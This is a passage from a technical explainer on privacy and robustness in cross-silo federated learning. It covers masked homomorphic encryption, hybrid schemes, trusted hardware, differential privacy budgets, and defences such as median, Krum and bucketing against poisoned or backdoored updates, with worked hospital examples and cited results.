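Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid the large noise by giving up the public key. Each silo i encrypts with its own secret key s_i, and all the silos use the same random a. During setup, they also agree on secret numbers r_i that add up to zero. If m_i is the silo's contribution, Δ the scale and e_i the noise, silo i sends

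b_i = Δm_i + e_i − a(s_i + r_i)

Because the silo generated e_i itself, it can later cancel that noise and put fresh noise f_i of ordinary size in its place. Its partial result is

h_i = a s_i − e_i + f_i

Adding b_i and h_i over all the silos removes the keys, the old noise and the r_i, leaving only the scaled total and the fresh noise. The r_i have the same role as the masks in secure aggregation. Without them, b_i + h_i for a single silo would equal Δm_i + f_i, which would reveal that silo's contribution.

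The method provably protects the silos that don't collude with the coordinator, as long as there are at least two of them, except for what the sum itself reveals. The proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol. The silos must also use a new value of *a* for every encrypted block, because reusing one would let the coordinator subtract two messages and see how an update had changed. Every silo has to help with decryption, so if one goes offline mid-round, the others cannot decrypt the total.

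### What it costs

The same paper compared the new method with threshold encryption for 32 silos and a model with about 16.4 million weights. The comparison included BFV, an alternative to CKKS that works with exact whole numbers. The upload sizes below follow from the reported settings, assuming the software packs the numbers tightly.

| | New method, BFV | New method, CKKS | Threshold, BFV | Threshold, CKKS |
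|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits sent per weight | 42 | 42 | 240 | 240 |
| Encrypted update from each silo | 86 MB | 86 MB | 492 MB | 492 MB |
| Joint decryption, per silo | 2.1 s | 2.3 s | 28.8 s | 37.3 s |
| Total computing time | 6.1 s | 6.4 s | 37.7 s | 53.0 s |

An unencrypted update with 32 bits per weight would be 66 MB. Each silo also has to send its partial decryption, which adds 86 MB in the new method and 246 MB in the threshold schemes. The total time covers one silo's encryption and decryption plus the coordinator's addition, on a single processor thread and without network delays. Even 53 seconds per round would be acceptable to most hospitals if local training takes an hour. The researchers were testing their own method, but they have published the code.

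*Hybrid* schemes try to reduce the silo's work. The silo encrypts its update with a fast symmetric cipher and encrypts only the cipher's short key homomorphically. The coordinator then uses the encrypted key to run the cipher's decryption, which leaves the update under homomorphic encryption without revealing it. Unlike with Fernet, the coordinator never has a usable key.

Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, built such a system with BFV and tested it on handwritten digits with 12 clients. Each client's upload was over 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone, but the download did not shrink, so total traffic only halved. The coordinator took 1,451 seconds to convert one client's update for a model of 8,000 weights. They found that conversion time grows in proportion to the model's size, so one update with 16.4 million weights would take about 34 days on the same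 machine.

Even the saving on uploads may be mostly an artefact of the comparison. At the settings used, one BFV ciphertext can hold 16,384 whole numbers, about twice as many as the model has weights. The hybrid upload already includes one such ciphertext, the encrypted key, at about 1.8 MB. If the BFV-only version had packed its weights fully, its upload should have been about the same size as the hybrid one.

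All the clients in this system shared the same homomorphic key, so any client that intercepted another's message could open it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) describes two fixes. In the first, the client adds a random mask to its cipher key before encrypting it, and the server removes the mask without decrypting the key. This took the client about 0.02 seconds. In the second, the client wraps the encrypted key in a further layer that only the server can remove, which took 0.35–0.38 seconds and increased the upload by 22–31%.

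Both fixes still depend on a trusted party to issue the keys and fail if the server colludes with a client. An ordinary encrypted connection would also stop the interception they were designed to prevent.

Encryption seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The hybrid system scored 97.4% on the digits, compared with 98.2% for BFV alone and 99.0% for unencrypted training. Correia and colleagues attribute part of the loss to rounding each weight to eight bits. With the mask added, the hybrid system scored 98.35%, although masking a key should not affect the model. Differences of about one point may therefore be partly due to chance.

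Hybrid schemes suit phones and small sensors better than organisations. A hospital with its own servers usually has enough computing power to encrypt the whole update homomorphically, so it has little reason to pass that work to the coordinator when doing so adds so much computation.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area that even the computer's owner cannot normally read. A consortium can use one as follows:

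1. The silos agree on the aggregation program and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if the program changes.
2. The processor signs a statement of which program is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each silo compares the fingerprints, then encrypts its update so that only the program in the sealed area can decrypt it.
4. The program decrypts the updates, averages them and releases only the result.

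Google's keyboard models now train in this kind of protected hardware. This is much faster than calculating on encrypted data because the program works with unencrypted numbers inside the hardware. The program can also look for suspicious updates before averaging them, which is difficult when individual updates can't be read.

In exchange, the silos have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. The signed statement proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, for example by measuring how long operations take or tracking which parts of memory a program uses.

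### The sum and the model can still leak

None of these methods makes the sum safe to read. In the previous section, a malicious coordinator recovered all 2,048 records from one client's gradients. If four silos with 512 records each send one gradient per round, their weighted sum is also a gradient over 2,048 records. In principle, a malicious coordinator could therefore recover patients' records from a masked sum, though not which hospital each patient came from. Homomorphic encryption prevents this attack as long as no silo passes the decrypted sum to the coordinator.

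The silos can also attack the model they receive. Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav (2026), in *HADES*, object to secure aggregation because it protects updates from the server but leaves every silo with a readable model. The model can stay encrypted throughout training, but this takes hours to days, depending on the network.

They propose a compromise that needs less computation: encrypting only the features they judge most sensitive and the part of the model that uses them. A second network trains on the remaining features without encryption, and the system combines the two networks' outputs. The protection depends on choosing the right features to encrypt, because an apparently harmless feature left unencrypted, such as a prescription, can reveal an encrypted diagnosis.

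Even if a model is fully encrypted, someone eventually has to be able to read its outputs. Kaynak and colleagues do not analyse attacks that exploit these outputs, such as membership inference.

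## What does adding noise protect, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Adding noise limits how much anyone can learn about one person's record from the updates or the finished model, whatever method of attack they use. Encryption cannot do this, because someone eventually reads the model. The loss of accuracy is often small when silos are large and the limit is loose, but it can cancel out the benefit of training together when silos are small and the limit is strict.

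### What ε and δ promise

Suppose two hospitals run the same training program on datasets that differ in only one patient. *Differential privacy* requires the results to be almost equally likely in both cases. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

*Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a level of deniability for each person. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ allows a small probability that the main limit fails, and researchers often set it to 0.00001.

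ε limits how confident an attacker can become that a certain patient was in the training data. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance and δ is zero, the result can raise that figure to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest possible ratio, e^ε | Attacker's certainty, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Real attacks may do much worse than these ceilings. But at ε = 10 the mathematics alone no longer rules out near-certainty.

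### Clipping, noise and the running total

Noise can hide a patient only if that patient's influence is limited. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the silo therefore *clips* each record's gradient by scaling it down to a threshold length C if it is longer. The silo then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the result.

In the earlier example, the gradient for the patient aged 63 was (12.6, 0.2, 28) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Its length is 30.7, so clipping to C = 1 gives roughly (0.410, 0.0065, 0.912) and 0.0065. Clipping alone does not protect the record here, because dividing the clipped weight gradient by the clipped bias gradient still returns it exactly.

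For ε up to about 1, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DPDL*, give the noise needed for a single release as

σ = (C/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.84, so the noise is much larger than the patient's gradient. It affects the model much less because the hospital averages over many patients. The noise in each entry shrinks to 0.0048 with 1,000 patients, or 0.048 with 100.

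Each further release weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values of all rounds add up, so 250 rounds at ε = 1 give a total of 250. Under tighter accounting, the noise per step needs to grow only with the square root of the number of steps to keep the total fixed.

Choosing batches at random also helps protect privacy. If each step uses 1% of the records and nobody else knows which, most steps do not involve a given patient. Large silos benefit more because a batch of a given size is a smaller share of their data.

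### One record or a whole silo

The same definition can protect a silo's entire dataset instead of one record. D and D′ then differ by all of one hospital's data, and the noise has to hide that hospital's complete update.

With few silos, adding enough noise to hide each silo's update usually reduces accuracy too much. Suppose five hospitals clip their updates to length C and want ε = 1 for one round. Each entry of the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 4.84C, which becomes 0.97C in the average. For a model with only 100 weights, the noise in the average has a typical length of 9.7C, while the real average update is at most C long. With 1,000 phones, the noise in each entry of the average would be only 0.0048C. Silos also usually take part in every round, so random selection of participants can't reduce the noise needed.

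Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, used five care units of an American hospital as silos. Protecting whole units would have given an ε between 100,000 and 1,000,000, whereas protecting individual rows of data gave 1.19 to 9.12, with the strongest protection in the largest unit.

Record-level protection also usually suits the purpose better. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, note that privacy laws typically protect the people whose data is used, and may even require the organisations to disclose that they take part. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for patients who trust their own hospital but not the others. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a framework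 for banks and hospitals, instead protects whole institutions.

A bank may have a reason to want that. Record-level protection does not hide its overall fraud rate, which depends on thousands of records.

The protection also depends on what counts as a "record". Tertulino's original data had 546,028 admissions from about 223,000 patients, so someone admitted five times has weaker protection than the reported ε suggests. The training data also included artificial cases made by blending real ones, which spreads one patient's influence over several rows that the privacy accounting treats as unrelated.

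### Where the noise is added

Suppose the sum of the updates needs noise with standard deviation σ. If each of n silos adds that much noise to its own update, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√n, because the variances add. If the silos use secure aggregation, nobody sees an individual update, so each silo can add noise with standard deviation of only σ/√n, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ.

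| Arrangement | Noise per silo | Noise in the sum | With ten silos | Whom the silos must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each silo protects itself | σ | σ√n | 3.16σ | Nobody else |
| Shared noise with secure aggregation | σ/√n | σ | σ | Enough of the other silos |
| Coordinator adds the noise | None | σ | σ | The coordinator, which sees every update |

Shared noise depends on most silos keeping their part of it secret. Colluding silos can subtract their own noise and updates from the sum. If nine out of ten collude, the last hospital is protected only by its own share of the noise, 0.32σ, and its ε is roughly three times as large as planned. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) showed that this attack works against earlier protocols and proposed one that resists it, but left the handling of silos that drop out mid-round to future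 work.

Heikkilä and colleagues instead increase each share. To withstand T colluders among N silos, each silo adds noise with a variance of at least

σ²/(N − T − 1)

The extra 1 is there because a silo can subtract its own noise even without colluding. If ten silos allow for three colluders, the total noise in the sum is 1.29σ. If three silos allow for one colluder, each must add the full σ, as much as it would without sharing the noise.

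On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the accuracy of the shared-noise method was indistinguishable from that of a trusted coordinator. It was significantly higher than when each silo protected its own data separately, especially for ε below 2.

When each silo adds its own noise, averaging across n silos reduces the noise from σ to σ/√n, while a silo training alone keeps the full σ. Liu and colleagues found a dataset on which local-only training beat FedAvg without noise but did worse than FedAvg when noise was added. A small hospital that needs strong protection may therefore have more reason to join a federation.

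The noise also affects which training method to choose. Fine-tuning the joint model locally brings back the noise that averaging had removed. Ditto uses more of the privacy budget because it trains a second model on the same records. Clustering also uses more when each silo tests several models on its data. Liu and colleagues got better results from a simpler method in which each silo trains one model and a penalty pulls it towards the average. But their comparison did not count the privacy used up by tuning that penalty.

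### Who loses accuracy

Clipping can move the joint model away from the silos or patients it already fits badly, because their gradients are the largest. In the two-silo example, silo A's gradient is w, silo B's is 4(w − 10), and the joint optimum is 8. Suppose each silo sends one gradient per round, clipped to C, and training starts from w = 0 with small steps and no noise.

| Clipping threshold C | Where training settles | Silo A's loss | Silo B's loss | Noise needed, relative to C = 2 |
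|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 128 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 4 |

At C = 2, silo B's gradient is −32 when training stops, but clipping reduces it to −2, which silo A's gradient cancels. Raising C removes the bias but requires more noise. Clipping individual records causes the same bias if silo B's records all pull strongly in one direction.

*First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) criticises earlier convergence proofs for assuming that gradients or differences between clients are limited, an assumption that often fails in practice and hides this bias. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) adjust the threshold during training based on the size of past updates. They report more stable training and better accuracy on three image datasets.

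Noise hurts small groups more because they have fewer records to average it out. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that differential privacy can create or amplify bias in this way. Silos may also choose different values of ε. Because FedAvg weights updates by record count, a large hospital with very noisy updates then has more influence than a smaller one with accurate updates. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) accounts for the noise when selecting clients, which improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10%.

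### How much accuracy medical models lose

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of pooled and federated training. Accuracy was often clinically acceptable near ε = 10 but fell sharply in many models near ε = 1, especially with small or varied datasets.

| Data and measure | No noise (%) | Moderate protection (%) | Strong protection (%) |
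|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, AUROC | 99.7 | 99.3 (ε = 8) | 92 (ε = 0.5) |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 90 | 87 (ε = 7.9) | 84 (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90.1 | 90 (ε = 10) | 81.6 (ε = 1) |
| Tabular data, AUROC | 98 | 92 (ε = 10) | 70 (ε = 1) |
| Skin photographs, accuracy | 69 | 61 (ε = 10) | 43 (ε = 3) |

Noise can reduce accuracy in ways that a single measure doesn't show. In Tertulino's test, noise lowered AUROC only from 0.898 to 0.896. But the share of deaths that the model flagged rose from 44% to 67%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 22% to 14%. Doctors would notice the extra false alarms. Training also took 4.1 times as long, because DP-SGD has to clip a separate gradient for every record.

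*HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026), the most discouraging test, used real silos to predict HIV infection among 4,716 men in 13 European cities, an average of about 360 per city. Without noise, federated training scored an AUROC of 0.607 and local-only training 0.565. The private method scored 0.629–0.650, but the least protected city had an ε between 22 and 224. At ε = 8 the score fell to 0.553, below local-only training without noise, and at ε = 4 it was 0.524, close to guessing. Rahman and colleagues concluded that useful accuracy and meaningful privacy did not coexist in these data.

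Better ways of adding noise may recover some of the lost accuracy. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy was 5–7 points higher with an adaptive scheme than with fixed noise under the same privacy limits.

### Noise against encryption on Swedish records

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) compared the two protections on Swedish national registry records of 660,427 people. The models used ten facts about each person, such as age, diabetes and medication, to predict a heart attack or heart failure within four years. There were 42,033 cases.

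The researchers divided the people into four silos to match the populations of Stockholm, Uppsala, Södermanland and Östergötland. Outside companies hosted the Stockholm and Uppsala silos on rented cloud machines, while the other two silos shared a server with the coordinator. Between 6.2% and 6.7% of the people in each silo were cases, so the study provides little evidence about strongly non-IID data. Training lasted 250 rounds, with 20 passes over the local data per round.

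In the table, sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it does not flag.

| Model | Training | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Pooled | 0.672 | 0.166 | 0.909 |
| | FedAvg | 0.680 | 0.184 | 0.897 |
| | FedAvg, encrypted | 0.686 | 0.190 | 0.901 |
| | FedAvg, noise | 0.657 | 0.079 | 0.896 |
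| Logistic regression | Pooled | 0.670 | 0.205 | 0.899 |
| | FedAvg | 0.663 | 0.204 | 0.892 |
| | FedAvg, encrypted | 0.664 | 0.205 | 0.893 |
| | FedAvg, noise | 0.623 | 0.018 | 0.988 |

Encryption barely changed accuracy. The network scored 0.006 higher with it than with plain FedAvg, which is less than the standard deviation of either score, about 0.01. With noise, the network found fewer than half as many cases at the same specificity. Logistic regression missed almost every case, partly because it flagged far fewer people overall, which also raised its specificity to 0.988.

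Sharma and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is more sensitive to noise because it has only 11 weights, compared with the network's 66. That conclusion does not follow from their experiment, because the two models had very different privacy settings, with ε at 1 for the network and 10,000 for logistic regression. They also consider encryption the more practical choice.

The network's ε of 1 covers only part of the privacy loss in one round. The researchers used a filter from NVIDIA's federated learning software that selects weights from an update, adds noise and sends them. According to NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy module*, the main ε setting covers only the selection. Sending the weights adds a further privacy loss equal to the number sent multiplied by a setting called noise_var.

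| | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of selection, ε | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cost of sending | 60 × 2 = 120 | 11 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Total per round | 121 | 21,000 |
| Total over 250 rounds | 30,250 | 5,250,000 |

The last row uses the simple addition in NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy in FLARE*. Heikkilä and colleagues call an ε of 50 or more "completely vacuous", and both models exceed that in the first round. One patient among tens of thousands probably changes an update much less than these totals allow for. But the filter clips the whole update rather than each patient's gradient, so it cannot guarantee this. NVIDIA recommends DP-SGD for stronger record-level accounting.

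Noise also seems unlikely to have caused the logistic regression's poor results. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy* (2021) sets the scale of the noise on the sent weights to twice the clipping limit divided by noise_var, so a higher noise_var means less noise. The noise scale equals the clipping limit for the network but is only 1/500 of the limit for logistic regression. The filter also draws weights at random with replacement, so each round it leaves out about a third of the 11 weights and sets their changes to zero. These omissions, or the clipping, are more likely causes. Running the filter without noise would test this.

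The running times need a similar check. For the network, plain FedAvg took 10.5 hours, the run with noise 17.4 and the encrypted run 17.7. Sharma and colleagues attribute the encrypted run's extra 7.2 hours to cryptographic overhead, but encrypting and decrypting took about 0.02 seconds per round, or 5 seconds in total.

Most of the gap seems to come from a delay at Stockholm, the slowest silo. Local training there took an average of 142 seconds per round, but the update reached the server only after 246 seconds. Over 250 rounds, 142 seconds adds up to 9.9 hours, close to the total for plain FedAvg, and 246 seconds adds up to 17.1 hours, close to the totals for the two protected runs. Sending the larger encrypted updates, about 5.4 MB each, cannot explain the delay, because the noise run was almost as slow without them. The cause may be something the two protected runs shared, such as the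 software that processes updates or the small rented machine at Stockholm.

The study supports using encryption to hide updates from the coordinator without losing accuracy. It does not measure how much accuracy would be lost under a meaningful differential privacy guarantee, and encryption cannot replace noise for hospitals worried about membership inference from the finished model. An earlier Swedish comparison by Brännvall, Linge and Östman, *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, also found that encryption preserved accuracy, but its results for noise were inconclusive. Brännvall and colleagues note that less noise is needed when it is combined with secure aggregation. Sharma and colleagues left such combinations for future work.

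## Can a dishonest participant corrupt the shared model?

Yes, one organisation that sends a false update can move the shared model as far as it likes under FedAvg. Other ways of combining updates limit the damage, but they can also discard those from an honest organisation whose records are unusual. This problem gets worse as the group gets smaller and its data more varied.

### False data, altered updates and backdoors

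*Poisoning* means corrupting the joint model through what a silo contributes. In data poisoning, the silo trains as agreed but on false records, such as frauds that a bank has marked as legitimate payments. In model poisoning, the silo alters the update itself. Model poisoning is more dangerous because the silo can send any numbers, including updates that no false records could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function whose gradient is always 0 or 1, whatever the data.

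Some attacks make the model worse for everyone. Even a drop of a few percentage points in accuracy can help a competitor, and it may go unnoticed because nobody knows how accurate the model should have been. A *backdoor* makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer only when the input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. Tests on ordinary scans won't reveal it, because the model works normally without the trigger.

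Honest mistakes can have the same effect as attacks. A hospital that enters the wrong code for a diagnosis trains on false labels, and a software fault can garble an update. Researchers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may send arbitrary wrong messages, whether from malice or malfunction. The coordinator usually can't identify the cause by examining the update, even though a coding error calls for correcting the records rather than expelling the hospital.

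### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates. Suppose five silos of equal size send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0 for one weight. Their mean is 1.6, but it would be 800.8 if the fifth silo sent 4,000 instead. *GuardFed* (2025) points out that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, so weighting the silos differently would not solve this.

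The table shows three common alternatives, where n is the number of silos and f is the number that may be dishonest.

| Rule | How it works | Result here | Dishonest silos it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 1.0 | f < n/2 |
| Trimmed mean | Removes the f highest and f lowest values for each weight, then averages the rest | 1.03 (f = 1) | f < n/2 |
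| Krum | Picks the one update that is closest to its neighbours | 1.0 (f = 1) | 2f + 2 < n |

Krum gives each update g_i a score, the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates:

s(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²

The update with the lowest score becomes the new joint update. In the example, each silo is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The silos that sent 1.0 score 0² + 0.1² = 0.01, and the fifth silo scores 2.9² + 3² = 17.41.

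With ten silos, the median can tolerate four dishonest ones and Krum three. Krum needs at least five silos to tolerate one dishonest silo. In their basic form, all three rules count every silo equally. A large hospital therefore loses its extra influence, but a dishonest silo gains nothing by exaggerating its number of records.

*Centred clipping* is a gentler method that starts from the previous round's result and limits how far each silo's value can differ from it. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the fifth silo's value counts as 1.5 and the new result is 1.1.

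### An attacker or a children's hospital?

If the fifth silo is an attacker, the median helps because it is 1.0, exactly the average of the other four. But if the fifth silo is a children's hospital whose patient data correctly give a value of 4.0, the correct average is 1.6. The median is still 1.0, the same as if the hospital had never joined.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that defences against dishonest participants can damage the shared model even when everyone is honest. They trained a network on handwritten digits with 20 honest participants, making each digit rarer than the one before. They compared plain averaging with Krum and the median, two methods of combining updates that are meant to limit a dishonest participant's influence. When the data were divided at random, all three scored about 98–99%.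 When the data were divided by digit, averaging scored 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%. They say that these last two models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

No rule that uses only the five numbers can solve the problem completely, because the numbers are the same whether the fifth silo is an attacker or a children's hospital. Any such rule must give the same result in both cases, but the right answer is 1.0 in one and 1.6 in the other. Choosing 1.3 minimises the worst-case error, but the result is still wrong by 0.3 in either case.

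Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. For any training method, there are sets of silos for which the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least a constant times

δζ²/μ

Here δ is the share of silos that may be dishonest, ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared gap between the honest silos' gradients and their mean, and μ is the smallest curvature of the honest silos' losses. More rounds of training do not reduce this error.

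Later work made the limits more precise. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, describe the differences between honest silos with two numbers. G is the part of the gap that remains at the joint optimum, and B is the part that grows with the joint gradient. They proved that the unavoidable error, measured by the squared gradient, is proportional to

κG²/(1 − κB²)

where κ measures how far the aggregation rule can be pulled from the honest average. Even the best rule has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f). For ten silos this is 0.125 with one dishonest silo, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. Averaging each silo's recent gradients before sending them (*momentum*) removes the lasting error from random batches, but not the error from differing data.

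Differing data also reduce the number of dishonest silos that any method can withstand. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives the limit as

f/n ≤ 1/(B² + 2)

If B is 0, up to half of the silos can be dishonest. If B is 2, the limit is a sixth, so a group of ten can include one dishonest silo. If B is 3, a group of ten cannot safely include any.

There are two ways around these results. The first applies when one model can fit every honest silo perfectly. The honest silos' gradients then all shrink to zero at the same point, so an attacker's updates stand out more as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the true optimum in this case if the share of dishonest participants is small enough. Large neural networks may come close to meeting this condition, but they cannot when the silos are two banks with conflicting definitions of fraud.

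In a small group, the coordinator can also use information that isn't in the updates. If the fifth hospital sends an unusual update, the coordinator can contact it and ask what kind of patients it treats. This is easy with ten organisations but impractical with a million phones, and it only works if the coordinator can see which organisation sent the update.

### Bucketing

*Bucketing*, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, mixes the updates before applying a robust rule:

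1. The coordinator shuffles the silos into random groups, or buckets, of size s.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose four silos send 0 and two send 3, so the mean is 1 and the median is 0. Now group the silos at random into buckets of two and take the median of the bucket averages. The two silos that sent 3 land in the same bucket one time in five, and the median is then 0. Otherwise, the bucket averages are 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the median is 1.5. Over many rounds, the result averages 1.2, which is much closer to the mean than the plain median is.

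The drawback of bucketing is that one dishonest silo can corrupt the average of its whole bucket. With six silos in three buckets, a single attacker is one sixth of the group but controls one third of the bucket averages. Two attackers in different buckets control two of the three averages, so the median is no longer safe.

Bucketing also does little to help a single unusual silo. With the original five values and buckets of two, the median is always between 1.0 and 1.1, however the coordinator shuffles the values. The children's hospital affects only one of the three buckets, and the median discards that bucket's average.

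The table shows Karimireddy and colleagues' results on digits divided by class, with and without buckets of two. In the attack, five of the 25 participants copied an honest participant's update, which gave that participant's data too much influence.

| Rule | No attack (%) | No attack, bucketing (%) | Copying attack (%) | Copying attack, bucketing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
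| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

The plain average did better than every robust rule against this attack. The copied updates were genuine, so the robust rules had nothing extreme to remove, and Krum and the median discarded honest data. Centred clipping did best of the robust rules, but someone has to choose its limit, and the right limit depends on how much the honest silos differ.

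*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that bucketing guarantees nothing in an individual round, because an unlucky shuffle may leave the differences between updates as large as before. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. In the paper's tests, this method estimated the average of the honest participants' updates more accurately than bucketing did, but the only children's hospital in a group would still look like an outlier.

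### When the plain average is safer

Robust rules can also be the wrong defence against false labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every participant follows the protocol but some have wrong labels, so its analysis also covers a hospital with an honest coding error.

Wrong labels can change a gradient only so much. If A is the largest gap between a poisoned silo's gradient and the honest average, the lasting error of the plain average is proportional to δ²A². For a robust rule, the error depends on ξ, the largest gap between an honest silo's gradient and that average. When the data differ strongly, A and ξ are about the same size. The error bound for the trimmed mean is then larger than that for the plain average by a factor of

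1/(1 − 2δ)²

ignoring constants. This is 1.6 when one silo in ten has wrong labels and 25 when four do.

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten participants, one of which had systematically wrong labels. When each participant held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate method on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, although every method was less accurate than averaging without an attack. When the data were divided at random, the plain average was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for the simplest model. The one-class division is the same extreme case that produced the 55-point drop described earlier, so the plain average's advantage may be smaller for real hospitals.

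A consortium therefore has to decide which risk concerns it most. If the main risk is bad labels and the members' data differ a lot, averaging with careful data checks may work better than the median. Plain averaging gives no protection against a member that sends altered updates.

### Testing updates on trusted data

Another kind of defence checks updates against data the coordinator trusts. In FLTrust, the coordinator trains on a small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own. This does not require most silos to be honest. But Ruan and colleagues point out that such a dataset is often unavailable. And if it contained only adults, the children's hospital could again look suspicious.

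Backdoors are harder to find by testing on clean data, because the model still performs well on it. Limiting the size of every update makes them harder to insert, and some defences also add noise. Stronger guarantees can reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that CRFL, which certifies predictions against limited backdoors, reached 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 divided among 1,000 clients, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

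### Checking updates that nobody can read

All these defences conflict with secure aggregation, which hides each silo's update from the coordinator. In the earlier example, the updates were 5, 7 and 3, and the masked messages were 19, 3 and −7. The median of the updates is 5, but the median of the messages is 3, which is useless to the coordinator because it depends on the masks.

One defence is to require each silo to prove to the coordinator that its update is within agreed bounds, using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which doesn't reveal the update. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems of this kind, such as RoFL. Larger models need more computation to prove and check the bounds. If the bounds apply to each weight separately, ten silos training a model with 16.4 million weights must together prove 164 million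 bounds in every round, and the coordinator must check them.

The proof shows that the numbers are small enough, but it doesn't show that they came from honest training. Suppose the five values above are changes to a weight and the limit is 2. An attacker can still send 2, which moves the mean from 1.0 to 1.2, and can do so again in the next round. Updates trained on wrong labels or carrying backdoors also pass if they stay within the limit. The limit would also force the children's hospital to cut its change from 4.0 to 2, even though it trained honestly.

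The coordinator can also compute a robust rule on encrypted updates. *A Decentralized Federated Learning using Reputation* (Chakraborty and Boudguiga) proposes a system that uses SABLE, which calculates the trimmed mean under homomorphic encryption. Each silo also proves that its encrypted input is well formed. The system is a theoretical design, so its overhead in practice is uncertain, but sorting encrypted numbers takes much more computation than adding them. Comparing every pair among ten silos takes 45 comparisons per weight, or about 740 million for a model with 16.4 million weights.

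Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, say that homomorphic encryption takes too much computation for large-scale federated learning. That seems too pessimistic for simple sums, which took seconds in the tests described earlier, but it may well be true of robust rules. Their method lets silos check that the coordinator added the updates correctly, but it assumes that no silo deliberately sends a false update.

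Encrypting the calculation also does not help the rule recognise honest but unusual data. Chakraborty and Boudguiga's system lowers a silo's reputation when its update is far from the combined result, so a children's hospital could lose reputation round after round. The system also decrypts each change in reputation, which reveals roughly how unusual each silo's update was.

Bucketing is a possible compromise in which the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates in each bucket. With ten silos in buckets of two, it could take the median of five averages, but each silo's update would be hidden only by being summed with one other. Trusted hardware, described earlier, avoids the conflict.

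Another difficulty is that adding enough noise to hide a whole silo makes honest updates look less alike. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proved a lower limit on the error of any method that both hides whole silos and resists dishonest participants. Even when every participant is honest, the limit is proportional to 1/n² for a group of n participants, so it is again highest for small groups. In the worst case, more records at each hospital do not help.

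### How realistic are the attacks?

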